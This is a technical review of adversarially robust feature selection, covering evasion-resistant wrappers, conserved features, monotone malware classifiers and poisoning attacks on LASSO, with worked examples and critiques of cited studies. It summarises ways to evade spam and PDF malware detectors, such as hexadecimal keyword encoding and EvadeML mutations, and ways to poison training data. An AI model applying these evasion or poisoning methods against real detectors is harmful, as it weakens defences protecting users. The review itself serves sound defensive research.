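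Finding the worst deletion is an optimisation problem nested inside another. Globerson and Roweis replace the inner problem with its dual, a minimisation with the same optimal value, and merge the two into a single quadratic programme. The number of variables grows with the number of samples times the number of features, and they considered the method feasible for about a thousand samples and a thousand features.

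Globerson and Roweis trained their method to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, using 50 images per digit, and then deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random from the test images. Its error rate rose more slowly than a linear SVM's. The method also did better on two collections of spam, although on one of them, with 185 word features, the advantage disappeared after about 20 deletions. Random deletion is a mild test of a defence against attackers. Globerson and Roweis also chose K, the number of deletions the method is trained to withstand, using held-out data with the same number of deletions as the test data. An operator would not know that number in advance.

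The features that the adversary deletes most often are the ones the classifier relies on most. In initial tests, ranking features by how often the adversary deletes them worked about as well as ranking them by information gain (the mutual information between a feature and the label). But a designer who kept only the top-ranked features would be keeping the ones an attacker most wants to delete.

### Scoring subsets on accuracy and hardness of evasion

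Zhang and colleagues simulate the attacker inside a wrapper. Let θ be a list of zeros and ones that records which features the classifier uses. To select m features, they solve:

maximise G(θ) + λ S(θ) over θ, subject to Σₖ θₖ = m

G is the classifier's performance without an attack, measured in the experiments as accuracy and estimated by cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest). S is how hard the classifier is to evade, measured as the average smallest change that makes a malicious sample pass as legitimate. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for security.

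To estimate S, the designer has to attack the classifier. For a linear classifier, a formula gives the best attack when the change is measured by straight-line distance. For non-linear classifiers, Zhang and colleagues use gradient descent. Each step lowers the sample's score while the classifier still labels it malicious, and moves the sample back towards the original once it passes as legitimate. They run the search from both the malicious sample and the nearest legitimate one, because a search from the malicious sample can get stuck where the score is flat. They keep whichever successful version is closer to the original. The search may miss a closer one, so the estimate of S can be too high.

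Forward selection then works as follows:

1. Start with no features.
2. Add each unused feature in turn to the current set, train a classifier on the result, and estimate G and S.
3. Divide λ by the largest S among these candidates.
4. Keep the feature with the highest G + λS, using the rescaled λ.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the set has m features.

Backward elimination starts with all the features. At each step, it tries removing each remaining feature and drops the one whose removal leaves the highest combined score. It stops when m features remain.

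Suppose three candidate features are left, λ is 0.5, and S is the number of words a spammer must change. The largest S is 5, so the rescaled λ is 0.1. The values of G and S in this table are invented.

| Candidate | G | S | G + 0.1 × S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 2 | 1.15 |
| B | 0.93 | 4 | 1.33 |
| C | 0.80 | 5 | 1.30 |

This wrapper adds B, whereas an ordinary one would add A. Choosing B gives up two percentage points of accuracy, but the spammer must then change four words instead of two. With λ = 0.9, the wrapper would add C and give up 15 points. The choice of feature depends heavily on λ. Even at λ = 0.5, raising S by a tenth of its maximum counts as much as five points of accuracy.

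The security term also changes how the method treats redundant features. A near-copy of a selected word adds little to G, so an ordinary wrapper is unlikely to select it. But the near-copy can raise S, because a spammer may then have to change both words. Keeping both can therefore help the method avoid the problem that Li and Vorobeychik found with small dictionaries.

### Results on spam and PDF malware

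Zhang and colleagues tested forward selection on the TREC 2007 collection, which contains about 25,000 legitimate emails and 50,000 spam emails. To keep the computation manageable, they first used information gain to cut more than 20,000 words to 500, so most words were removed without considering an attacker. They then compared their method with ordinary forward selection, using a linear SVM and sets of 100 to 400 words. They set λ to 0.5, aiming to maximize security while lowering the true positive rate without an attack by no more than 1%.

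The simulated spammer could change up to 20 words, either with full knowledge of the filter or by attacking a substitute trained on 500 emails. Zhang and colleagues measured the true positive rate with the filter set to block 1% of legitimate emails. Without an attack, the two methods did not differ significantly. Under attack, the adversary-aware method was significantly better for every set size and both kinds of spammer. It made evasion more laborious but did not prevent it, since a spammer who knew which words the filter used could still evade it almost every time by changing 20 words, even when working from the substitute.

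For PDF malware, the features were counts of 114 keywords. The classifier was an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can learn a curved boundary. Zhang and colleagues used backward elimination with λ = 0.9 and kept between 23 and 91 keywords. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but not remove any.

The adversary-aware method detected more attacks on average in most cases. But the results varied widely between runs, which each used only 500 training files, and few differences were statistically significant when the attacker had full knowledge. When the attacker had a substitute model, the improvement was significant for sets of 23, 46 and 68 keywords once the attacker added more than three keywords. It was not consistently significant for the set of 91.

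The method mostly kept keywords that were more common in malicious files. An attacker who can only add content can easily imitate a keyword count typical of legitimate files, but cannot remove keywords typical of malware.

Simulating attacks at every step takes a lot of computation. Forward selection from 1 to 499 of the 500 words examines about 125,000 candidate sets, and the designer must train and attack several classifiers for each one. Non-linear classifiers take even longer to attack. Zhang and colleagues point out that selection usually happens offline, so the extra time may be acceptable. The delay is a bigger problem for a filter that needs frequent retraining.

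### Cheaper substitutes for a simulated attack

Earlier researchers had proposed weight evenness as a measure of a linear classifier's security that needs no simulated attack. The idea is that an attacker must change more features if no single weight dominates. To calculate it for d features, sort the absolute weights from largest to smallest and let cₖ be the share of the total that belongs to the k largest. Then:

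E = 2/(d − 1) × (d − Σₖ cₖ)

E is 1 when all weights are equal and 0 when one feature has all the weight. For weights of 3, 2 and 1, the cumulative shares are 0.5, 0.83 and 1, so E = 0.67.

Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers on 200 samples each and found almost no correlation between weight evenness and hardness of evasion. They suggest this is because the evenness formula uses only the weights and ignores how the data are distributed. For example, a filter might add 2 points for each of three words, subtract a fixed number of points, and flag any email with a positive score. Its weight evenness is 1 whether it subtracts 5 points or 1. If it subtracts 5, a spammer can get an email with all three words past it by deleting one of them, but if it subtracts 1, the spammer must delete all three. More even weights may still help, as they did in the tests by Demontis and colleagues,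 but evenness alone is a poor guide to which of two classifiers is harder to evade.

Zhang and colleagues saw another possible shortcut in the PDF results. If an attacker can only increase feature values, a filter method could favour features with low values in legitimate samples, which makes those samples harder to imitate. A designer can identify these features from the data without training or attacking a classifier.

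Wu and Li (2018), in *Adversarial mRMR against Evasion Attacks*, added robustness under attack as a criterion to minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), a popular filter method that favours features related to the label but not to one another. They compared their method with plain mRMR, an ordinary wrapper and Zhang and colleagues' method on spam and PDF malware, assuming an attacker with full knowledge. They report better performance under attack in less time, with comparable accuracy. However, the robustness criterion can conflict with mRMR, which penalises the near-duplicate features that make a spammer's work harder. To keep those features, the robustness criterion has to outweigh the penalty.

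A standard feature selection method can also serve as a defence. *Methods for Improving Robustness against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (McCarthy, 2023) applied recursive feature elimination to a classifier of network traffic. Attacks tended to need larger changes when the classifier used fewer features, and McCarthy argues that larger changes are easier to detect. But McCarthy measured the changes by mean squared error, which averages over the features, so the same change to one feature produces a larger error when there are fewer features. Bao and colleagues' normalised distances have the same problem.

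### Features the attacker cannot give up

A simulated attack on the numbers that represent a file can produce changes that would break real malware. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, therefore looked for conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without losing the malicious function. In a PDF, one is the path to a script that runs when someone opens the file. Another is the path to the document's pages, which a script may need. Harmless files have this path too, so a conserved feature may be of little use in telling whether a file is malicious.

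Tong and colleagues studied classifiers with yes-or-no features. One of these classifiers, SL2013, checks a PDF for 6,087 structural paths. They identified eight of these paths as conserved. They attacked SL2013 with EvadeML, which repeatedly inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a malicious PDF and runs each version in a sandbox to check that it still behaves maliciously. SL2013 withstood the attack for 16 of 100 malicious PDFs. A version that used only the eight conserved features withstood it for all 100.

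Using few features did not by itself prevent evasion. Tong and colleagues also trained a linear SVM with an L1 penalty strong enough to leave eight features. Only three of these were conserved, and the classifier was easy to evade. L1 selection favors features that separate the two classes in the training data, and some of these reflect carelessness that an attacker can easily fix, such as leaving out the author's name.

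But the conserved features alone made a poor detector of ordinary malware. At a false positive rate of 4%, the classifier missed 11% of malicious files that nobody had altered to evade it, and checking only whether a file contained JavaScript missed 14%.

Tong and colleagues therefore kept all the features and used the conserved ones to make their simulated attacks more realistic. They repeatedly attacked the classifier, added the altered feature lists to its training data and retrained it. In one version the simulated attacker could change any feature, and in another it had to leave the conserved features unchanged. For comparison, they retrained the classifiers on PDFs produced by EvadeML. The table shows how often each version withstood a new EvadeML attack.

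| Classifier | Original | Any feature can change | Conserved features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |

Hidost, a later version of SL2013, merges paths with the same or similar meaning, leaving 961 features. Merging equivalent features is one of Li and Vorobeychik's remedies, but it did not protect Hidost from an attack that could also insert and delete content.

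Retraining on EvadeML gave the best result for SL2013 but did not protect well against other attacks. MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add to malware, evaded most of the EvadeML-trained classifiers every time but never evaded those retrained with conserved features fixed.

Features are conserved only if the program that extracts them can detect them. Tong and colleagues rewrote important keywords as hexadecimal codes, which the PDF format allows but one classifier's extraction program did not recognise. A classifier that used only conserved features then failed every time. The version retrained with those features held fixed still withstood 98% of the attacks, probably because it also used other features. All of this work concerned PDFs, and Tong and colleagues defined conservation only for yes-or-no features.

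### Scores that can only rise

If an attacker can only add content, the designer can use a monotone classifier, whose score never falls when a feature increases. A linear classifier is monotone if it has no negative weights. Bao and colleagues suggest removing features of harmless behaviour, which achieves this.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) sets out the conditions under which this works. If an attacker turns program P into P′ without lowering any feature, and the classifier is monotone, then P′ scores at least as high as P. So if the classifier labels P malicious, it still labels P′ malicious. This guarantee has no perturbation budget, or limit on the size of the change. That suits malware, because victims don't look at a file's contents and attackers can therefore make large changes without harming their attack.

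The features must meet the first condition too. A count of suspicious strings meets it, but the proportion of strings that are suspicious does not. If 3 of a program's 10 strings are suspicious, adding 20 harmless strings leaves the count at 3 but lowers the proportion from 30% to 10%. Counts can also fall when an attacker swaps equivalent commands. Replacing the Windows function CreateFile with CreateFileEx lowers the count of CreateFile, but the sum of the two counts stays the same. Gimenez and colleagues propose a method called ERDALT that learns combinations like this sum from examples of attacks. They prove that it is robust if the designer knows the effect of every transformation the attacker can use. In practice ERDALT can learn only from the examples in its training data, so they call it empirically robust.

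Gimenez and colleagues also argue that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotone classifier on suitably processed features. This is true because, if an attacker cannot turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one, the verdict itself is a feature the attacker cannot lower, and a classifier that repeats it is monotone. The result guarantees that suitable features exist, but a designer still has to find them.

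Monotone classifiers tend to miss more malware because signs of harmless behaviour cannot lower a file's score. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that monotonicity reduced the detection rate on later samples by 13% in earlier work by Incer and colleagues. The paper proposes a weaker requirement for PDFs that restricts the effect of insertions only for malicious files, so harmless content can still make a harmless file look safer.

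*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents MalSets, an Android malware detector designed to avoid this loss of accuracy. A standard neural network on yes-or-no features begins by adding together the lists of numbers assigned to the features that are present. If a malicious feature contributes 3 at some position in the list and four harmless ones contribute −1 each, the total is −1, which hides the malicious feature. MalSets instead takes the largest number at each position, so the result stays at 3. Adding features can never lower this maximum, and because the final layer has no negative weights, it cannot lower the score either.

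MalSets also does not use feature selection. Most Android detectors use a fixed list of features chosen during training and cannot use any others. A standard list of 10,000 features covered only 27% of a typical app's features in the test period, and 85% of the distinct features in that period had not occurred in the training year. MalSets converts the text of each feature into numbers with a general language encoder, so it can use features that first appear after training.

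Herzog and colleagues trained MalSets on apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested it on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. None of the five kinds of attack they tried, which inserted up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps, evaded it. MalSets also matched the best existing detectors when there was no attack. This finding is more informative than the first, which the design guarantees for attacks that only add features. A monotone detector still cannot recognise malware that differs from harmless apps only in what it lacks. Herzog and colleagues also leave out attackers who remove or disguise features, as the hexadecimal attack on PDFs did.

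### Combining importance and robustness in an ensemble

Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, avoid simulating attacks by giving each feature a score. The score combines permutation importance with sensitivity, which they measure by adding small random noise to the feature and recording how much the accuracy changes. Each measure is a share of the total over all features. The combined score is:

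resilience = importance + (1 − sensitivity)

One defense trains several classifiers on feature subsets of different sizes. Half of the subsets contain the features with the highest resilience, a quarter contain the most important ones, and a quarter contain the least sensitive ones. The defense also adds random noise to the training data and uses a random third of the classifiers to label each input, so that an attacker who sends queries gets less consistent answers.

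In their test, the attacker saw only the predicted labels and searched for a small L2 change to the input. The attack succeeded every time against an ordinary SVM and 32% of the time against the ensemble, which was also slightly more accurate on clean data (96.5% against 94.2%). Removing feature selection raised the success rate against the ensemble to 51%, more than removing either the added noise or the random choice of classifiers did.

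This evidence is weak, however. The data were 600 artificial samples with 10 features, and Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the ensemble with other robust classifiers. The attack also relies on binary search, in which one inconsistent answer can lead to a wrong result. An attacker could reduce this problem by repeating each query several times and using the most common answer.

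The resilience score can rate a useless feature as highly as an important one. A feature with 30% of the total importance and 30% of the total sensitivity has a resilience of 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, the same as a feature with no importance and no sensitivity. A classifier is often sensitive to the features that matter to it, so the two terms may largely cancel. Sensitivity to random noise is also a poor guide to the effect of a change that an attacker has chosen carefully.

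### What each method assumes about the attacker

The methods differ most in which changes they expect an attacker to make.

| Method | Changes it covers | Example of a change it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case deletion (Globerson and Roweis) | deleting up to K features | adding words typical of legitimate email |
| Adversary-aware wrapper (Zhang and colleagues) | changes that the simulated attack can make, with larger ones costing more | a large change that takes the attacker little effort |
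| Retraining with conserved features fixed (Tong and colleagues) | changes to any other feature, with larger ones costing more | hiding a conserved feature from the extraction program |
| Monotone classifier (Herzog and colleagues) | adding any amount of content | removing or disguising content |
| Selective ensemble (Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues) | small changes found by querying the model | an attack based on full knowledge of the ensemble |

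An attacker can fail even with a change that a method's assumptions don't cover, as the hexadecimal attack on the retrained PDF classifier shows, but the method gives no particular reason to expect protection against such changes.

Monotone classifiers offer the strongest guarantee, even against an attacker who knows everything about the model. They suit malware detection, where adding content is much easier than removing it. They suit spam filtering less well, because a spammer can delete or misspell a suspicious word as easily as add a harmless one. The wrapper's assumption that each changed word has some drawback for the spammer is more realistic there, although Zhang and colleagues' results show that 20 changes are usually enough to evade detection.

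## Can an attacker corrupt the feature selection itself?

All of these methods learn from training data that the attacker has not touched. A poisoning attacker can make a method select the wrong features by adding or altering training samples. Attackers often have the opportunity to do this. Some spam filters retrain on emails their users label, so a spammer with an account can contribute to the training data. Researchers also collect malware with honeypots, machines they leave vulnerable on purpose, and an attacker can plant files there.

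*Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) sets out a framework for attacks on feature selection and distinguishes them by goal. An availability attack raises the overall error until the classifier is useless, while an integrity attack changes the selection slightly to make later evasion easier. For example, a spammer might try to stop a filter from selecting the words they use most, or a malware author might try to make a detector rely on keywords that are easy to add. An integrity attack may be harder to notice, because the classifier can remain accurate on ordinary inputs. Xiao and colleagues tested only an availability attack, using malware data.

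### The attack as a two-level problem

The designer chooses the weights that best fit the training data, and the attacker chooses a poisoning point that makes those weights as bad as possible. Let L(D, w) be the average squared-error loss of a linear model with weights w on the data D, plus λ times a penalty on the weights. If the attacker adds one point, x_c, with a label fixed in advance, the problem is:

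maximise L(D, w\*) over x_c, where w\* minimises L(D ∪ {x_c}, w)

The poisoning point influences the weights but does not count towards the loss that the attacker maximises, because it will not be among the inputs the classifier receives later. Li and Vorobeychik's game has a similar structure, but here the attacker moves first.

Xiao and colleagues attacked three methods that differ only in the penalty: the LASSO; ridge regression, which penalises the squared weights; and the elastic net, which combines the LASSO and ridge penalties. Ridge regression removes no features by itself, but a designer can keep only those with the largest absolute weights.

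### Poisoning a PDF malware detector

The test used counts of 114 keywords in malicious and harmless PDFs. Xiao and colleagues trained each method on 300 files, tested it on 5,000 others, and averaged the results over five runs with different random samples. They capped each keyword count at 20. Without a cap, an attacker could put thousands of copies of a keyword in one file and give that file almost unlimited influence over training.

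Without poisoning, the LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net all had very low error rates. When poisoning points made up 20% of the training data (75 points added to the original 300), the LASSO's error rate rose from about 2% to 20%. The other two methods did slightly better. The optimised attack was much more effective than copying random training files and flipping their labels. It worked about as well when the attacker had no access to the training data and used 300 similar files instead.

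The selected features changed much sooner. With less than 5% poisoning (at most 15 added points), the LASSO's feature selection was almost unrelated to its selection on clean data.

### Kuncheva's stability index

To measure this effect, Xiao and colleagues used an index from Kuncheva's *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* (2007). It compares two sets of k features, chosen from the same d features, by the number r that they share. Some overlap occurs by chance. If someone picks both sets at random, they share k²/d features on average. The index subtracts this number and scales the result so that identical sets score 1:

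I = (r − k²/d) / (k − k²/d)

For the PDF data, d is 114. If k is 30, two random sets share 900/114, or about 7.9 features, on average. The index then takes these values:

| Features shared, out of 30 | Index |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.32 |
| 8 | about 0 |
| 0 | −0.36 |

The correction matters more for larger sets. If k is 50, two random sets share about 22 features, so an overlap of 44% is no better than chance.

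Xiao and colleagues compared the features selected with and without poisoning, for both the top 30 and the top 50. The index fell quickly towards zero, especially for the LASSO and the elastic net. A value of zero means that the poisoned selection has no more in common with the clean one than a random set would. They conclude that the attacker can control the selection almost arbitrarily, but the index shows only that the attacker can disrupt it. The attacker may still be unable to make the method choose a particular feature.

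### Steering the selection

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection*, Li, Lai and Cui (2020) tested whether an attacker can choose which features LASSO selects. Their attacker sees the whole dataset and alters existing samples rather than adding new ones, within a limit on the total change. The attacker decides which weights to shrink, enlarge or leave alone.

In one experiment, the LASSO predicted the octane rating of petrol from its spectrum at 401 wavelengths, with 80% of the 60 samples used for training. The attack shrank the weights of two chosen wavelengths, gave weight to two that previously had none, and barely changed the weights of two that the attacker wanted to leave alone. On the test samples, R², the share of the variation in octane ratings that the model explains, fell from 0.979 to 0.694.

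This shows that an attacker with full knowledge can steer the LASSO's feature selection. But accuracy fell enough to alert anyone who tested the model on clean data, so this was not the subtle attack that Xiao and colleagues describe. The octane experiment also had no second stage in which the attacker exploits the new features to evade a classifier.

### Why the LASSO suffered more than ridge regression

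Xiao and colleagues suggest that ridge regression was more stable because it uses more features and spreads the weight more evenly, so each training point has less influence on the selection. For example, suppose two keywords almost always occur together and the model needs a total weight of 1 on the pair. The LASSO's penalty is the same whether one keyword has all the weight or each has half, since 1 + 0 = 0.5 + 0.5. A few added points can therefore decide which keyword it keeps. The ridge penalty depends on the squared weights, which add up to 1 if one keyword has all the weight and 0.5 if they share it equally, so ridge regression tends to keep both.

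Sparse models are also easier to evade when the attacker's effort grows with each feature changed. Xiao and colleagues think both weaknesses arise because the L1 penalty protects against random variation in the data, whereas attackers of either kind push the data in a consistent direction.

Ridge regression's feature selection was more stable, but its error rate still rose almost as much as the LASSO's. Poisoning can distort the weights of the right features as well as bring in the wrong ones.

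### Why stability under resampling is not enough

Kuncheva designed the index to measure how much a feature selection depends on which samples happen to be in the training set. Her method repeats the selection with different random splits of the same data and averages the index over all pairs of runs. A high average means that the selection depends little on the split. It does not show that the selection will also withstand poisoning, because an attacker's changes add up instead of largely canceling out as random ones do.

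Whether the LASSO leaves out a feature depends on the sum, over all training samples, of the feature's value times the model's prediction error. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, and not an average as in Xiao and colleagues' formula, the feature stays out as long as this sum is no larger than λ in absolute value. If an attacker adds a sample in which that feature is 1, all the others are 0 and the target value is 1, a model that has no constant term and leaves the feature out predicts 0 for it. The error on this sample is therefore 1, and the sum rises by 1.

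Suppose there are 10,000 training samples and each product is typically about 1 in size. If the products vary independently, collecting new data changes the sum by about √10,000 = 100. A feature whose sum is 300 below λ will stay out in nearly every random resample, but an attacker can bring it in by adding 301 samples, or about 3% of the training data. More data makes the selection more stable under resampling, because random variation grows only with the square root of the number of samples, but the effect of a fixed percentage of poisoned samples grows in proportion to that number.

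### How much the attacker needs to know

*A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) uses added samples of this kind to study what an attacker gains from seeing the training data. If the threshold λ is 20, it takes four added samples to select a feature with a sum of 17 and nineteen to select one with a sum of 2. An attacker who sees the data can pick the feature closest to the threshold, but one who knows only the data's distribution may have to guess which feature that is, because it depends on chance variation in the training set.

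Deng and colleagues prove that this difference can be arbitrarily large. For any number of added samples and any two success probabilities, they construct a LASSO problem with normally distributed features. In this problem, an attacker with access to the data succeeds with at least the higher probability, while no attacker without access exceeds the lower one. Both attackers must keep each added sample below a fixed size.

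This seems to conflict with the PDF results, where an attacker with similar files did about as well as one with the real training data. The amount of noise may explain the difference. One of Deng and colleagues' datasets, used to predict lung cancer, had 187 smokers and 19,993 genes. With so few people per gene, many irrelevant genes come close to the selection threshold by chance, and an attacker who saw half the data still could not identify which one would be easiest to get selected. Partial knowledge helped much more on the MNIST digits, which are less noisy. The PDF data had only 114 keywords, and the weaknesses of a detector trained on one set of files probably carry over to a detector trained on another. The attackers also had different goals, since Deng and colleagues' attacker only has to change which features are selected.

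Keeping the training data secret can therefore be a useful defence when there are many noisy features and few samples. Deng and colleagues suggest it for organisations that train a model jointly using cryptographic methods, so that each sees only its own data. Secrecy is unlikely to help much if an attacker can collect data with the same weaknesses.

### Relearning the penalty on trusted data

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, argue that Xiao and colleagues were too pessimistic because they kept λ constant however much poison the attacker added. A designer who has a small set of trusted samples can choose λ again after the attack, picking the value with the lowest error on those samples. Ordinary cross-validation does not offer this protection, because its validation data also contains poisoned samples.

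A larger λ makes it harder for an attacker to add features. If λ rises from 20 to 40, the feature with a sum of 17 needs 24 added samples instead of four. But the LASSO also drops useful features that no longer reach the threshold, so keeping λ large reduces accuracy when there is no attack.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on pairs of image classes, such as handwritten 0s and 8s. They used 5,000 training samples and 500 or 1,000 trusted ones, and replaced up to 35% of the training data with poisoning points. Their attacker knew the trusted samples and how the designer would choose λ. When the designer relearned λ, the error under attack rose only moderately, and accuracy without an attack did not fall. This held for both the L1 and squared penalties. The chosen λ rose with the amount of poison and then levelled off. A larger trusted set did not always help,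 partly because the attacker could use it too.

Relearning λ protected the selected features less well than it protected accuracy. Kuncheva's index fell as the amount of poison increased, whichever penalty and value of λ Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used. A large constant λ generally kept the features more stable than the relearned one, which they had chosen to minimise error. Their results therefore weaken Xiao and colleagues' conclusion about accuracy more than the one about feature selection. Relearning λ is less useful to a designer who wants to know which genes matter in a disease than to one who only needs accurate predictions.

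### Cleaning the data and robust regression

Data sanitisation means removing or relabelling suspicious samples before training. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe the limits of several versions. Checking how much each sample harms the model is too slow for many applications. Outlier detection works against attackers who don't plan for it, but other researchers have designed poisoning points that evade it. Relabelling samples whose labels differ from those of their neighbours can fail if the poisoning points are close together and share the same label.

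Xiao and colleagues propose robust versions of the LASSO as future work but do not test them. One common version gives each training sample its own correction term and puts an L1 penalty on the corrections. If a few samples have very wrong target values, they receive large corrections and influence the weights less.

The added samples in the λ example would be difficult for either approach. If the designer has scaled every feature to mean 0 and variance 1, a target value of 1 is unremarkable. All but one of their features are exactly average, so these samples lie closer to the centre of the data than most real ones. A search for duplicates would find them, but an attacker could vary them slightly to avoid this.

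A brief search found no test of poisoned feature selection from 2025 or 2026, for neural networks or for simpler models, though one may exist. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) addresses a related problem by training a model to discard features whose contribution is unstable under small worst-case changes to the inputs. In poisoning, by contrast, an attacker can add entirely new samples and choose their labels. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, covers "feature space attacks", but the features there are hidden activations. In these attacks, the attacker alters training samples so that the network represents them much like a chosen target input, and the trained network then misclassifies that input.

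Carnerero-Cano and colleagues poisoned small neural networks with two hidden layers. Relearning the penalty limited the damage even more clearly than it did for logistic regression, but they measured only the networks' error, not which inputs the networks relied on.

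## How are features selected in neural networks, and does it protect them?

Some feature selection methods for neural networks select inputs, and others select hidden activations. An attacker gains nothing by changing an input that the network ignores. Ignoring a hidden activation doesn't guarantee this protection, because every input can still influence the remaining activations.

### Removing an input from a network

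In a linear model each input has one weight, and setting that weight to zero removes the input. In a network each input has a separate weight for every unit in the first hidden layer, and removing the input requires setting all of them to zero. Suppose a network takes the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit as input and has 100 units in its first hidden layer. If training sets a random 90% of the 78,400 weights to zero, the chance that a given pixel loses all 100 of its weights is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The network would almost certainly still use every pixel.

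An L1 penalty may not make weights exactly zero. *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) points out that, with ordinary gradient descent, a designer has to pick a cut-off after training and delete the weights smaller than that in magnitude. The penalty moves each weight towards zero by a fixed amount per step. If that amount is 0.02, a weight of 0.03 that nothing else affects goes to 0.01, then −0.01, then 0.01 again, and never settles at zero.

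Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, solve both problems by adding a direct linear connection from the inputs to the output. The prediction becomes θ·x + g(x), where g is an ordinary network and θ contains one weight per input. Training solves:

minimise L(θ, W) + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|, subject to |Wⱼₖ| ≤ M |θⱼ| for every j and k

L is the average loss, and Wⱼₖ is the weight from input j to unit k of the first hidden layer. If θⱼ is zero, all the first-layer weights of input j must be zero, so input j has no effect on the network's output. The constant M controls how far the network can depart from a linear model. With M = 0, only the direct connection remains and the method is the LASSO. A very large M gives an ordinary network. The default is 10, so an input with a direct weight of 0.02 can have first-layer weights of up to 0.2.

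To reach exact zeros, LassoNet corrects the weights after each gradient step. For each input, it finds the nearest weights that satisfy the constraint, while also penalising the direct weight. Like the LASSO's shrinkage, this correction stops at zero. Training starts with all the inputs and raises λ in small steps, continuing from the previous solution, until no inputs are left. This produces networks of many sizes with roughly the computation needed to train one. Starting with few inputs and adding more gave higher test errors.

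Lemhadri and colleagues used LassoNet to choose 50 input features from each of six datasets, then trained a new network on those features alone. On MNIST, accuracy was 87.3% with the 50 selected pixels and 92.8% with all 784. On a smartphone sensor dataset with 561 features, accuracy was 84.9% with the 50 selected features and 85.3% with all of them. LassoNet matched or beat three other selection methods on all six datasets.

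Stochastic gates remove an input by multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1. The gate for input j is:

zⱼ = max(0, min(1, μⱼ + noise))

The noise is drawn afresh during training from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the network learns μⱼ along with its weights. The noise lets the designer penalise the expected number of open gates, which changes smoothly with μⱼ. The actual number changes only in jumps, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly. The penalty is λ Σⱼ Φ(μⱼ/σ), where Φ(μⱼ/σ) is the probability that gate j is at least partly open. If σ is 0.5, lowering μⱼ from 0.5 to −0.5 reduces this probability from 84% to 16%. After training, the designer removes the noise, and any gate with μⱼ at or below zero stays shut.

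A shut gate cuts off all of an input's weights at once. Unlike the LASSO's penalty, this one does not shrink the weights of the remaining inputs. Researchers still use these gates. *GRAFT* (2026) puts them in a model that predicts survival times and applies the same gates to everyone in a training batch so that the selection reflects the whole population.

Neither LassoNet nor stochastic gates takes an attacker into account. Meymani and Razavi-Far's study of standard selection methods gives some indication of what happens when a small neural network is attacked. All four methods reduced the network's loss of accuracy under every attack. However, on a score that weights the 16 malware classes equally, recursive feature elimination made the stronger attack on test inputs more damaging. The attacks on test inputs were weak, so even the favourable results are little evidence of protection against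 an optimised attack.

### Training LassoNet on worst-case changes

*Adversarial LassoNet* brings attacks into the training of LassoNet. It defines the sensitivity of the network at an input x with label y as the largest rise in the loss ℓ that a small change r can cause:

S(x, y) = max [ℓ(x + r, y) − ℓ(x, y)] over all r with L2 size at most ρ

Finding this maximum exactly takes too long to repeat throughout training. The method therefore treats the loss as a straight line near x, in which case the worst change points along the gradient ∇ℓ:

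S(x, y) ≈ ρ ‖∇ℓ‖₂, with r = ρ ∇ℓ / ‖∇ℓ‖₂

For example, if the gradient for two inputs is (3, 4) and ρ is 0.1, the worst change is (0.06, 0.08), which raises the loss by about 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The error in this estimate is at most a constant times ρ², and the constant is larger if the gradient changes quickly near x.

Training then replaces LassoNet's loss with a mixture of the loss on clean and altered inputs:

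(1 − α) ℓ(x, y) + α ℓ(x + r, y)

The constraint and the L1-type penalty do not change, and no feature receives its own stability score. The altered data affects selection indirectly, through the loss. A feature stays in the network only if reducing the loss pulls its direct weight away from zero more strongly than the penalty pulls it back. If a feature helps on clean data but adds to the loss on altered data, the pull away from zero is weaker and the penalty is more likely to remove the feature.

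The method assumes that inputs with only an accidental connection to the label are more sensitive to small changes, which need not be true. In a linear model with two classes, the worst L2 change of size ρ reduces the margin y(w·x) by ρ‖w‖₂, whether the weights belong to meaningful inputs or accidental ones. Training against such changes discourages large weights in general. Like ridge regression, it favours spreading the weight among correlated inputs rather than selecting only a few.

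The results on a small dataset for detecting lung cancer fit this explanation. The dataset contains 87 samples, each with 1,264 measurements of a light spectrum. The table shows test accuracy when the two methods keep similar numbers of inputs.

| Inputs kept | LassoNet | Adversarial LassoNet |
|---|---|---|
| about 120 | 72.1% | 52.9% |
| 256 to 272 | 62.1% | 76.4% |

The first result is 19 points worse and leaves the network no better than guessing, though the paper describes it as only slightly worse. With more inputs, the adversarial version is clearly better. Neighbouring points in a spectrum tend to be correlated, so a method that shares weight among them would need to keep more of them.

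In the main comparison, LassoNet reached 72.1% accuracy with 119 inputs, and the adversarial version reached 76.4% with 256. Accuracy rose because there were fewer false alarms, but the share of cancers detected fell from 85.7% to 71.4%, a serious drawback for cancer screening. The paper gives two figures for the share of cancer-free samples that LassoNet classified correctly, 77.8% and 58.6%. Only the second is possible, because the overall accuracy of 72.1% must lie between the accuracies for the two classes. All these figures are uncertain because the test set had fewer than 20 samples.

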